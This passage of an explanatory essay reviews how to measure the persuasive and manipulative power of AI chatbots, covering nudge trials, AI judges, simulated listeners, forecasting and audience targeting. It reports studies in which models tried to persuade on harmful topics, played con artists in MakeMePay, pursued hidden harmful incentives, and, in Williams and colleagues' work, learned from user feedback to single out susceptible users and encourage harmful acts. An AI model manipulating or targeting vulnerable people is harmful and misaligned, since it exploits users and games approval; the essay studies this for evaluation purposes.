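DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent (roughly 5 points) of the 7.3-point gap to selective publication in the academic sample, made worse by its small trials. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the academic ones more often involved in-person contact. In their working paper, they had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap, so the exact share depends on the statistical model.

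The academic results show signs of selection. When each trial is classified by its most significant result, more than four times as many academic trials fall just above the significance threshold as just below it. The nudge units' trials show no such jump. Academics also don't seem to have been better at designing nudges, because the federal trials with direct academic involvement had an average effect of only 1.0 point.

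The nudge units' average is limited too, because it excludes changes of default, which government teams could rarely make, and combines unlike things. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) make the second criticism of the 8.7-point academic figure in *Meaningless Means #2*. Mertens and colleagues note that their own criteria admitted only 7 per cent of the studies DellaVigna and Linos analysed, so the two sets of evidence overlap little. Yet in both, the published average looks several times too high.

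### When the data are false

Correcting for publication bias assumes that the published results are real. In 2012 a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In one experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 per cent more than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

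As described, the study had a good design, with random assignment, thousands of customers and an outcome that mattered to them. But in 2020 the original researchers, with two others, reported that the effect failed to replicate. In 2021 the Data Colada bloggers, working with anonymous colleagues, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances, but in this dataset every mileage from 0 to 50,000 was about equally common and none was higher. The journal retracted the paper that September.

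No choice of control group or sample size would have prevented this. It helps if more than one party holds the record. In an AI trial, for example, the survey firm could send the raw answers to the developer and an outside auditor at the same time.

### Intentions and meter readings

Two recent experiments on AI and nudges offer lessons in design. In the first, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to three groups. One group saw no nudge, another saw a sample message with usage figures and comparisons with other people, and the third saw the same kind of message plus savings tips written by a language model. All the students then rated their intention to conserve on a scale with a maximum of 5. The average was 3.63 with no nudge, 3.79 with the message alone and 3.93 with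 the message and tips.

The AI-written tips therefore raised students' stated intention by 0.14 points, but nobody measured how much water or electricity the students used. A student who has just read advice about shorter showers knows which answer would look good, and can give it without taking shorter showers. For comparison, Mertens and colleagues describe a field experiment with more than 600,000 American households, in which letters comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours' cut consumption by 2 per cent.

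The paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 18.0 per cent, which is the largest increase that a statistical model estimated for any one student. The average increase was about 8 per cent. That figure also depends on where the scale starts. If the lowest possible answer was 1, as is usual on five-point scales, relabelling the answers 0 to 4 would turn the same change into 11 per cent.

The comparison also can't show that the AI mattered, because no group received ordinary tips written by a person. To find out what the AI added, an evaluator would include such a group and read the meters in the students' dormitories before and after the tips.

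### Letting prior preference cancel out

The second experiment tested AI agents instead of people. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, built on six language models, shop in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product in each pair for some agents and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction for others. A control group saw neither nudge.

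An agent that picks the preselected tomatoes might have picked them anyway. The researchers dealt with this by counterbalancing, which means nudging half the agents towards one product and half towards the other. Suppose a share q of agents would choose product A without a nudge. Among agents whose target is A, a share q choose the target by preference alone, and among those whose target is B, a share 1 − q do. The average is

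[q + (1 − q)] / 2 = 50 per cent

whatever q is. If 80 per cent of agents prefer A, a useless nudge that always favoured A would appear to succeed 80 per cent of the time, but a counterbalanced one would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Randomly assigning which side a chatbot argues works for the same reason.

The control group chose its randomly assigned targets about 50 per cent of the time. Agents chose the preselected product 92 per cent of the time with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off and 86 per cent with it set to high. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively.

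The subjects were AI agents, so the results matter to someone who lets an agent do the shopping, but they don't measure how strongly an AI assistant can nudge a person. Even for agents, the satisfaction label is an awkward test of bias, because high satisfaction is a sensible reason to pick one carton of milk over an otherwise similar one.

Counterbalanced tests can also hide a difference between nudges in opposite directions if only the average effect is reported. If 95 per cent of people already prefer A, a nudge towards A can add at most 5 percentage points, while a nudge towards B could add far more. Evaluators should therefore report the effect in each direction.

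### What effect to plan for

An evaluator has to guess the effect size before choosing a trial's sample size, and a guess taken from journals can make the sample far too small. For 80 per cent power, detecting the academic average, a rise from 26.0 to 34.7 per cent, takes about 430 people per group, while detecting the nudge units' average, a rise from 17.2 to 18.6 per cent, takes about 11,800. If the true effect is the nudge units' average, a trial with 430 people per group has about an 8 per cent chance of a significant result. Any significant increase it found would be at least 5 percentage points, more than three times the true effect.

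Asking experts may not help much. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, and the median forecast was 4 percentage points. Professional nudge designers came closer, with a median of about 2.

A sensible starting assumption is that an AI shifts real behaviour by 1 to 2 percentage points if it only changes wording, adds a reminder or mentions what other people do. Changing the order of options may do more. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose the sponsored book about 7 points more often than chance when the chatbot's only tactic was to show that book first. Roughly 400 people used that chatbot, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2 and 11 points, and it is prudent to plan for 2 or 3.

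Defaults need a pilot study because their effects can be much larger and depend heavily on the setting. They also need a careful outcome measure, because someone who never noticed the bottled water in the basket will count as having chosen it. The evaluator should therefore record both how many people leave the water in the basket and how many keep it after a clear reminder that it is there.

All these figures are for nudges applied to everyone alike. An assistant that adapts its nudges to each user, or predicts whom to nudge, might do better, but the evidence from letters and menus can't show by how much. It might also do harm in some settings. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (2025) that researchers cannot yet reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, fail or backfire. The trial should therefore be able to detect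 an effect in either direction.

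## Can forecasts, AI judges or simulated people replace human participants?

Trials with thousands of people per group are slow and expensive, and some kinds of persuasion are too dangerous to try on anyone. Many evaluators therefore use substitutes that measure something other than a change in a real person's belief. A model could score well on most of these by prediction alone, without changing anyone's mind.

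| Substitute | What it records | Could a model score well by prediction alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic detector | Manipulative tactics, or attempts to persuade, in the model's messages | No, but it could score highly and influence nobody |
| Persuasiveness rating | How convincing a reader finds an argument | Yes, if it can guess what the raters like or already believe |
| Engagement | Likes, clicks and shares | Yes, if it can guess who already agrees |
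| Simulated listener | What an AI playing a person answers after the message | Only if it can choose the listener, the claim or the side |
| Forecast of belief | Another AI's estimate of what a person will believe afterwards | Yes, if it can pick people who already agree |

An evaluator can run a simulated listener twice from the same starting point, once with the message and once without, and so observe both Y(1) and Y(0), which is impossible with a person. But both outcomes come from a language model, and they are useful only if people respond in much the same way.

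### Attempts and tactics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how often models try to persuade. It covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to mass murder. The researchers told a model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who began by disagreeing. A separate evaluator model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. When GPT-4o was the persuader, it tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every request to help directly with the same acts.

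On a sample of messages that excluded plain refusals, the evaluator's labels matched the majority view of three human readers 84 per cent of the time. But it did little better than chance at rating the strength of a model's attempt on a 100-point scale, and it often gave the same few scores, such as 85.

An AI judge can replace a human reader to label manipulative cues in a message because both judge the same text. The label doesn't show how the message affected anyone's beliefs. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict belief change.

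### Ratings and likes

Some evaluators ask readers how persuasive an argument is. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, describes a test based on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. OpenAI collected old posts with persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders saw a post with one reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these scores, OpenAI calculated the probability that a random AI reply outscored a random human one. For GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, this was about 80 to 90 per cent, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

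The graders had not written the posts, so nobody measured whether anyone changed their mind. A percentile also doesn't measure the size of an advantage. If graders gave every human reply a 3 and every AI reply a 4, the AI would be at the 100th percentile, whether that extra point meant many more changed minds or none.

Replacing the graders with an AI judge is cheaper still. Anthropic tried this in 2024 and found that the AI's scores did not correlate well with human judgements. The company suspected that models favoured their own arguments, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the social understanding the task needs. AI judges have since done better at comparing two texts. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) found that a GPT-4o judge agreed with 77 per cent of 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications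 was more persuasive. That figure measures agreement about the texts, not the texts' effect on readers.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more promising result. An AI judge's scores for effect separated successful from unsuccessful r/ChangeMyView replies well. But the researchers left out the effect score for counselling data that lacked patients' reactions, which suggests that the judge read the poster's reaction as well as the argument. If so, the judge could recognise a concession that had already happened, which is much easier than forecasting one.

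Engagement data come from real people but have an obvious selection problem, because likes and clicks depend partly on who sees a post. *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) notes the growing use of language models to write marketing content, and marketers can easily count likes and clicks. Suppose a chatbot shows a post about unsafe tap water to 10,000 people who already distrust the water. A thousand like it, and nobody's belief changes. Another chatbot shows its post to 10,000 people who trust the water, persuades 300 of them and gets 50 likes. The first chatbot is 20 times as successful if success is measured in likes. Showing each post to a randomly chosen half of one audience would make the comparison of likes fair, but likes would still measure approval, which people can give without changing their minds.

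### Simulated listeners

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta, the forum's mark of a changed mind. Eight models played the original poster and read one reply at a time, judging whether it had changed "their" view. Because of the pairing, a model could not score well just by guessing which posters were open-minded.

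The best model, GPT-5.5, matched 59 per cent of the real verdicts and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, matched 54 per cent, while a coin toss would match half. Perfect agreement was not possible, because some posters change their minds without awarding a delta, but these scores are still low.

The models also differed greatly in how often they accepted a reply as persuasive. From the reported error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent. An evaluator could therefore get either success rate for the same arguments, depending on which model played the listener. Averaging the answers of several models may not help much, because the models' answers matched one another considerably more than they matched people's. Long replies and links swayed both people and models, but people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material,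 while models more often accepted replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. A persuader trained on simulated listeners might learn to repeat people's own words instead of telling them something new.

Dementaviciute and colleagues examined whether automated tests agree with each other. They adapted nine published tests, seven of which use a simulated listener, and ran them on the same 15 models. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between the model rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Among the five most advanced models it was 0.00, so the choice of test may largely determine which of these looks most dangerous. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests and last on another.

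A low score can reflect unwillingness instead of inability, because some models won't do what the test asks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play a game that required tricking the listener into saying a codeword. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as told, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent across models. The 91 per cent may be inflated if the model complied mainly when the false claim was plausible.

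Some simulated tests also lack a baseline. In MakeMePay, another test in OpenAI's card, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79 per cent of conversations, but only 9 per cent of the available money. To learn how much of this was due to manipulation, an evaluator would also need conversations in which o3-mini simply asked for a donation.

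*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener that breaks each message into separate claims, updates an explicit network of beliefs and then puts the result into words. This is an alternative to having a language model improvise a character. The researchers also ran conversations with 171 people, but 162 of them talked to a persuasive AI. That apparently leaves nine for the control conversations, too few to check how well a simulator reproduces what people believe when nobody tries to persuade them.

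### Three forecasting tasks

A forecaster might predict what a person believes now, what they will believe after a message, or how much difference the message makes. Suppose four residents rate the danger of their tap water from 0 to 100, and their ratings would stay the same without a message.

| Resident | Rating now | Rating after message | Effect | Forecast now | Forecast after message | Forecast effect |
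|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | +4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cara | 70 | 74 | +4 | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Dev | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 86 | −4 |

The forecasts of current ratings are perfect. The forecasts of later ratings are off by only 4 points on average, and their correlation with the true ratings is above 0.99. Yet the forecast effects have zero correlation with the true effects. The message is forecast to reduce belief by 2 points on average, but it raises belief by 2 points.

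This can happen because the residents differ by up to 80 points, while the message moves nobody by more than 4. A forecaster who knows where people start has nearly all the information needed to predict where they will end up. To test whether an AI can forecast influence, an evaluator has to score its forecasts of the effect separately.

### The PUPPET study

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compared tactic detectors and forecasts with measured changes in belief. Its PUPPET dataset contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after five to ten exchanges with the chatbot, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

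The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the chatbot. The versions had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one or none, and either used the person's profile or did not. A harmful incentive might be to steer people towards premium products, and its benign counterpart was to point out cheaper options. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden incentives.

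Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction, and by 15.8 points in a smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. For eight of the nine scores, the correlation with the size of the belief change was between −0.05 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. People also find tactics hard to label. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55 per cent of the messages they both read.

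So the detectors cannot replace belief ratings, but the tactics may still have affected people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so someone who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's goal counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. The changes also include movement unrelated to the hidden incentive. A more direct test would use many versions of a chatbot and check whether those with higher detector scores moved people further in the intended direction, relative to a control group.

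The researchers also had four language models forecast each person's final rating from the statement, the first rating and the full conversation. The forecast change (the forecast minus the first rating) had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change. Adding people's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only one model.

The forecasts were less useful than these correlations suggest. Predicting no change for everyone would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average, because that was the average change. Without personal profiles, GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points on average, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 15.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 16.6. GPT-4o's advantage is somewhat clearer on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. All four models are well behind today's best, which may forecast better.

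Part of the correlation could also be regression to the mean. If nobody is persuaded and both sets of ratings are equally spread out, a forecaster who simply expects high ratings to fall and low ones to rise will achieve

correlation with actual change = √((1 − reliability) / 2)

With a reliability of 0.8, this is 0.32, not far below the models' scores. The conversations may have improved Shen and colleagues' forecasts beyond this level, but measuring by how much would require a forecast from the first rating alone.

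Shen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models systematically underestimated how much people's beliefs change. But in their detailed results, GPT-4o's forecast changes were on average 1 to 2 points too low, while Gemini's and Llama's were 1 to 3 points too high. We can't tell from these averages whether the models underestimated the size of the changes, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of the participants' beliefs rose by 20 points and the other half's fell by 20, a model that forecast a rise of 10 for the first group and a fall of 10 for the second would have an average error of zero, even though each forecast was half the right size.

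Even a perfect forecaster in this study would have predicted only how far people moved from their first rating, not the effect of the conversation.

### Forecasting whole experiments

Language models have done much better at forecasting average effects on groups. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024 working paper) used 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how people would answer in each condition, and the forecast effect was the difference between the simulated answers across conditions. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

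The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Forecasts remained highly correlated with results for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results does not explain the correlation. But the forecast effects were systematically too large, an error that correlation does not detect. If every forecast were double the true effect, the correlation would be 1, yet a chatbot with a real effect of 6 points would be forecast at 12 and appear to break a 10-point safety limit.

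Correlations were also lower across 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that each test many treatments), although pooled expert forecasts did about as well. Megastudies are closer to an evaluator's task of comparing similar chatbots, because their treatments are usually meant to change the same outcome.

More training can make simulated participants more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, their best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36 per cent better. But a model can match answers in each condition more closely without getting better at predicting the small difference between conditions.

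### What would justify a substitute?

The case for substitutes is strongest where a human trial would be unethical. Nobody should test whether a chatbot can recruit unsuspecting people to a terrorist group, but Kowal and colleagues could safely test whether it would try. Their test takes about ten minutes for a model run on a company's servers. Because they are fast, substitutes are also useful for screening prompts before a trial with people, though a poor screen may miss the most persuasive prompt.

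Replacing the trial altogether requires much stronger evidence. An evaluator would need a set of randomised trials with people, each with a control group, and the substitute's estimate for every trial, recorded before anyone saw the results. They could then fit

measured effect = a + b × estimated effect

A good substitute would have an intercept (a) near 0, a slope (b) near 1 and little scatter around the line. The trials should include the most capable models, because Dementaviciute and colleagues found no agreement between tests for those models. The evaluator should report refusals separately, and would have to repeat the check if developers began training models against the substitute, because that training could change a model's effect on the substitute without changing its effect on people.

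For safety decisions, the most serious error a substitute can make is to pass a model that persuades people. If human trials identify 20 persuasive models and the substitute flags all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

An imperfect substitute can still make a human trial more precise. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine AI predictions with data from randomised experiments. A simple version works like this:

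estimated effect = forecast effect in the population + (measured effect in the trial − forecast effect in the trial)

Suppose a model forecasts how each of a town's 10,000 adults would answer with and without a message, and its forecasts give an average effect of 12 points. In a trial with 1,000 of those adults, chosen at random, the measured effect is 5 points, but the forecasts for the same people give 11. The forecasts were 6 points too high in the trial, so the estimate for the town is 12 − 6 = 6 points. This estimate is unbiased even if the forecasts are poor. It is more precise than the trial alone if the forecasts track people's answers closely, but can be less precise if they don't.

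## When does skill at prediction add to the power to influence?

Forecasts can make a trial more precise, but they might also make a chatbot more influential. One view is that evaluators should subtract predictive skill from any measure of manipulation, because foreseeing that someone will reject a claim doesn't affect or harm anyone. The opposing view is that finding persuadable people is part of what makes a manipulator effective. A swindler with a mediocre story can do well by telling it only to people who will believe it, and an evaluator who tested the story on a random sample would underestimate the swindler.

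Skill at prediction can add to a model's influence through effect targeting, where the model chooses people by how much it predicts a message will change their answer. If those predictions are good, the same message changes more minds. In outcome targeting, the model chooses people by how it predicts they will answer, which by itself adds nothing to its influence.

### Two ways to choose an audience

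Suppose a town has equal numbers of three kinds of resident, and a chatbot can message only a third of the town.

| Residents | Reject the claim without the message | Reject it with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 90% | 91% | +1 point |
| Unsure | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Trusting | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

The message's average effect on the whole town is 6 percentage points. A chatbot that targets outcomes writes to the distrustful residents, and 91 per cent of them then reject the claim, but the message caused only 1 point of that. A chatbot that targets effects writes to the unsure residents. Only 65 per cent of them reject the claim afterwards, but the message caused 15 points of that. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would wrongly rank the first chatbot as more influential.

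Let τ be the effect on one person, Y(1) − Y(0), and let C be 1 for people the model chooses and 0 for everyone else. Then

E[τ | chosen] = E[τ] + Cov(C, τ) / P(C = 1)

The last term is the contribution of targeting. It equals the message's effect on chosen people minus its effect on random people, so it is also the interaction in the four-cell experiment. It has the same form as the selection effect, with τ in place of Y(0). In the example, it is +9 points for effect targeting (15 − 6) and −5 points for outcome targeting (1 − 6). If a model will choose its own audience when deployed, an evaluator should subtract the selection effect but keep the interaction.

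Effect targeting works only if a message moves some people more than others. In experiments by Costello and colleagues that randomly assigned which side a chatbot argued, the estimated swing was more than twice as large for the most persuadable quarter of participants as for the least persuadable quarter.

Effects are also much harder to learn than outcomes. Company records show what millions of people did, so a model can be trained to forecast outcomes and tested against those records. No record contains the effect τ for any person, so a model needs data from experiments, or data that resemble experimental data, to learn which kinds of people respond most.

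### Customers about to leave

Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is most likely to leave and sending them an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether these are the right people to contact. In one, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. In the other, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal notice. Only some customers got the offer in each experiment, so a machine-learning method could estimate how much it changed the behaviour of each kind of customer.

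The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones the offer swayed most. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave increased departures. These comparisons came from simulations on the experimental data, as Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, so the companies did not run the competing rules side by side.

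An offer can backfire by making people think about a bill they had been ignoring. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* quotes Ascarza on a campaign that recommended new plans to subscribers. For some, seeing what they spent was "a wake-up call", and for others the new plan was a reason to look at competitors. Departures were highest among subscribers whose use was falling or highly variable. A model that predicts who will leave would presumably pick out many of the same people.

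Later evidence also supports this. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two field experiments in which companies ranked customers by how much an offer would change their behaviour and spending, after costs. These campaigns were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

### Students who had not yet applied

The clearest numbers come from *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), which analyses two experiments, in 2017 and 2018, on reminders to renew applications for American federal student aid. The experiments covered over 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York. All of them got the colleges' usual emails, and a randomly chosen group also got extra texts and emails designed by behavioural scientists. In 2017, the extra messages raised the share who applied by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage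 points, from 37 to 43 per cent.

Athey and colleagues then asked whom a college should remind if it could remind only half of its students. They did not need a new experiment, because chance had already decided who got reminders. For any rule that picks students,

share applying under the rule = share applying with no reminders + share picked × (rate among picked students who got reminders − rate among picked students who did not)

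They built each rule on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating until they had tested on every tenth. A rule therefore couldn't score well merely by fitting the students whose data they had used to build it.

Reminding only the half who were least likely to apply would have raised applications from 36.5 to about 38.5 per cent, which is less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have produced half of that gain. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have raised applications to 41.2 per cent, achieving about 68 per cent of the full gain (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 77).

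Dividing each increase by the share of students picked gives the average effect on the students picked under that rule, which was about 4 points for the unlikely applicants and about 9 for the students with the largest estimated effects. The interaction was therefore negative for the first rule and positive for the second, by roughly 2 to 3 points in each case.

The reminders worked best on students who were already close to applying. The first rule is intuitive because students who are unlikely to apply have the most room to improve, but they were also the furthest from applying, and a text message is a weak prompt. Some had dropped out, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

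The forecasts of who would apply were still useful. If the less likely half of students accounted for under a third of the gain, the more likely half accounted for over two-thirds, so ranking students from most to least likely would have worked well with the same predictions.

The best rule also used those predictions. It assumed that a reminder adds a fixed amount, β, to the logarithm of every student's odds of applying. In simplified form, if p₀ is a student's chance of applying without a reminder and p₁ the chance with one,

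log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β

A β of 0.27 would raise a 37 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. It would add 7 points to a 50 per cent chance, but only 1 point to a 5 per cent chance and 2 points to a 90 per cent chance. The rule therefore puts students with middling chances first. Reminding half of the students in this order would have achieved about 75 per cent of the full gain, slightly more than under the rule that estimated effects directly from students' characteristics. Direct estimates are noisy because effects vary less than outcomes do. A 10-point difference between two students' predicted effects corresponded to a real difference of only about 5.5 to 8 points.

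So skill at predicting outcomes can add to influence if outcomes and effects are related and somebody knows how they are related. Here the randomised trial supplied that knowledge. Someone with only the forecasts could have ranked either the most likely or the least likely applicants first, and the more obvious order was worse than choosing students at random. The relationship may also differ in other cases. A stronger intervention, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might work best on the students least likely to apply.

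A person's current view gives some indication of how much they can be persuaded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for political positions. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale, but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. A chatbot that picks people who already agree with it would therefore have less effect than average.

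### What a model gains by knowing its listener

A model can also use what it knows about a person to choose what to say. If software assigns people to the model at random, this personalisation cannot produce a selection effect, so any belief change it adds is influence.

In early studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when it matched them to people's psychological profiles (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024).

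*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation in live debates. The researchers randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. They also randomised the topic, the side each participant argued and whether the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

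| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, relative to an uninformed human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it does not measure the value of the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data does. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and published an *Author Correction* in September. In the corrected analysis, the data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent and a P value of 0.07. They now urge caution in crediting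 GPT-4's advantage entirely to personalisation.

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. Testing that would require comparing how much the information helped GPT-4 persuade with how much it helped humans, and the correction doesn't report that comparison. Participants in the debates also argued for an assigned side, and they tended to move towards that side in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal information. Part of GPT-4's lead over humans in that condition may therefore come from preventing participants from persuading themselves.

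A much larger test found only a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalised the models in three ways. The simplest method put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. The second trained models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same information to train a separate model that chose between possible replies. Across all three methods, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

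Other changes had larger effects. Telling the model to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to provide facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27 per cent more. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

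The two studies are compatible. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the corrected interval includes both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit. A trial that small would not have detected an average benefit of 0.43 points.

The benefit may also really have been larger in the debates. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot learns about its listener as they talk, even without a profile. People in the British experiments talked with the AI for nine minutes on average and could explain what they thought, so a profile might have added little. Debate participants defended a randomly assigned side, so their arguments revealed less about their own views. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, which would make choosing the right argument more important. Neither study tested these explanations, but an evaluator could do so by comparing how much a profile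 helps a chatbot persuade people in a single message and in a long conversation.

### Choosing between replies

Personal details added little to persuasion, but predicting which reply would be most persuasive added more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the predictor selected the one with the largest predicted effect. On open-source models, this added 2.32 points to the average effect. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

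The predictor did not have to separate influence from existing belief. All the candidate replies were for the same person at the same moment, so Y(0) was the same for each of them. If Y(a) and Y(b) are what the person would believe after replies a and b, then

Y(a) − Y(0) > Y(b) − Y(0) exactly when Y(a) > Y(b)

For any one person, the reply that leads to the highest final belief also has the largest effect, because the person's baseline belief, Y(0), is the same whichever reply the model chooses. Y(0) differs between people, so the person with the highest final belief may not be the one a reply affects most. Getting better at forecasting beliefs after a reply can therefore help a model choose what to say without helping it choose whom to target.

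The gain was smaller, averaging 0.63 points, for models that large companies had already post-trained. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been too alike to give the predictor much choice. On the open-source models, picking replies this way also cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

### Singling out the susceptible

A model can learn to target people without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get approval from simulated users, who rated replies with a thumbs up or down. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. A short description of each user hinted at their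 character.

Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while responding appropriately to everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. It learned this without being told to look for vulnerable people, because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval. Training on feedback works somewhat like an experiment here, because the model tries different replies and learns which kinds of user reward them.

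The reward was approval, and these users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the result does not show that the chatbot changed what they would do. In another scenario, users were unsure whether to take a harmful action, and training greatly increased how often they took it. That is an effect on behaviour, though only in simulation. But all the users in that scenario gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit, so the scenario did not test whether the chatbot would target only some of them. The researchers ran no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons.

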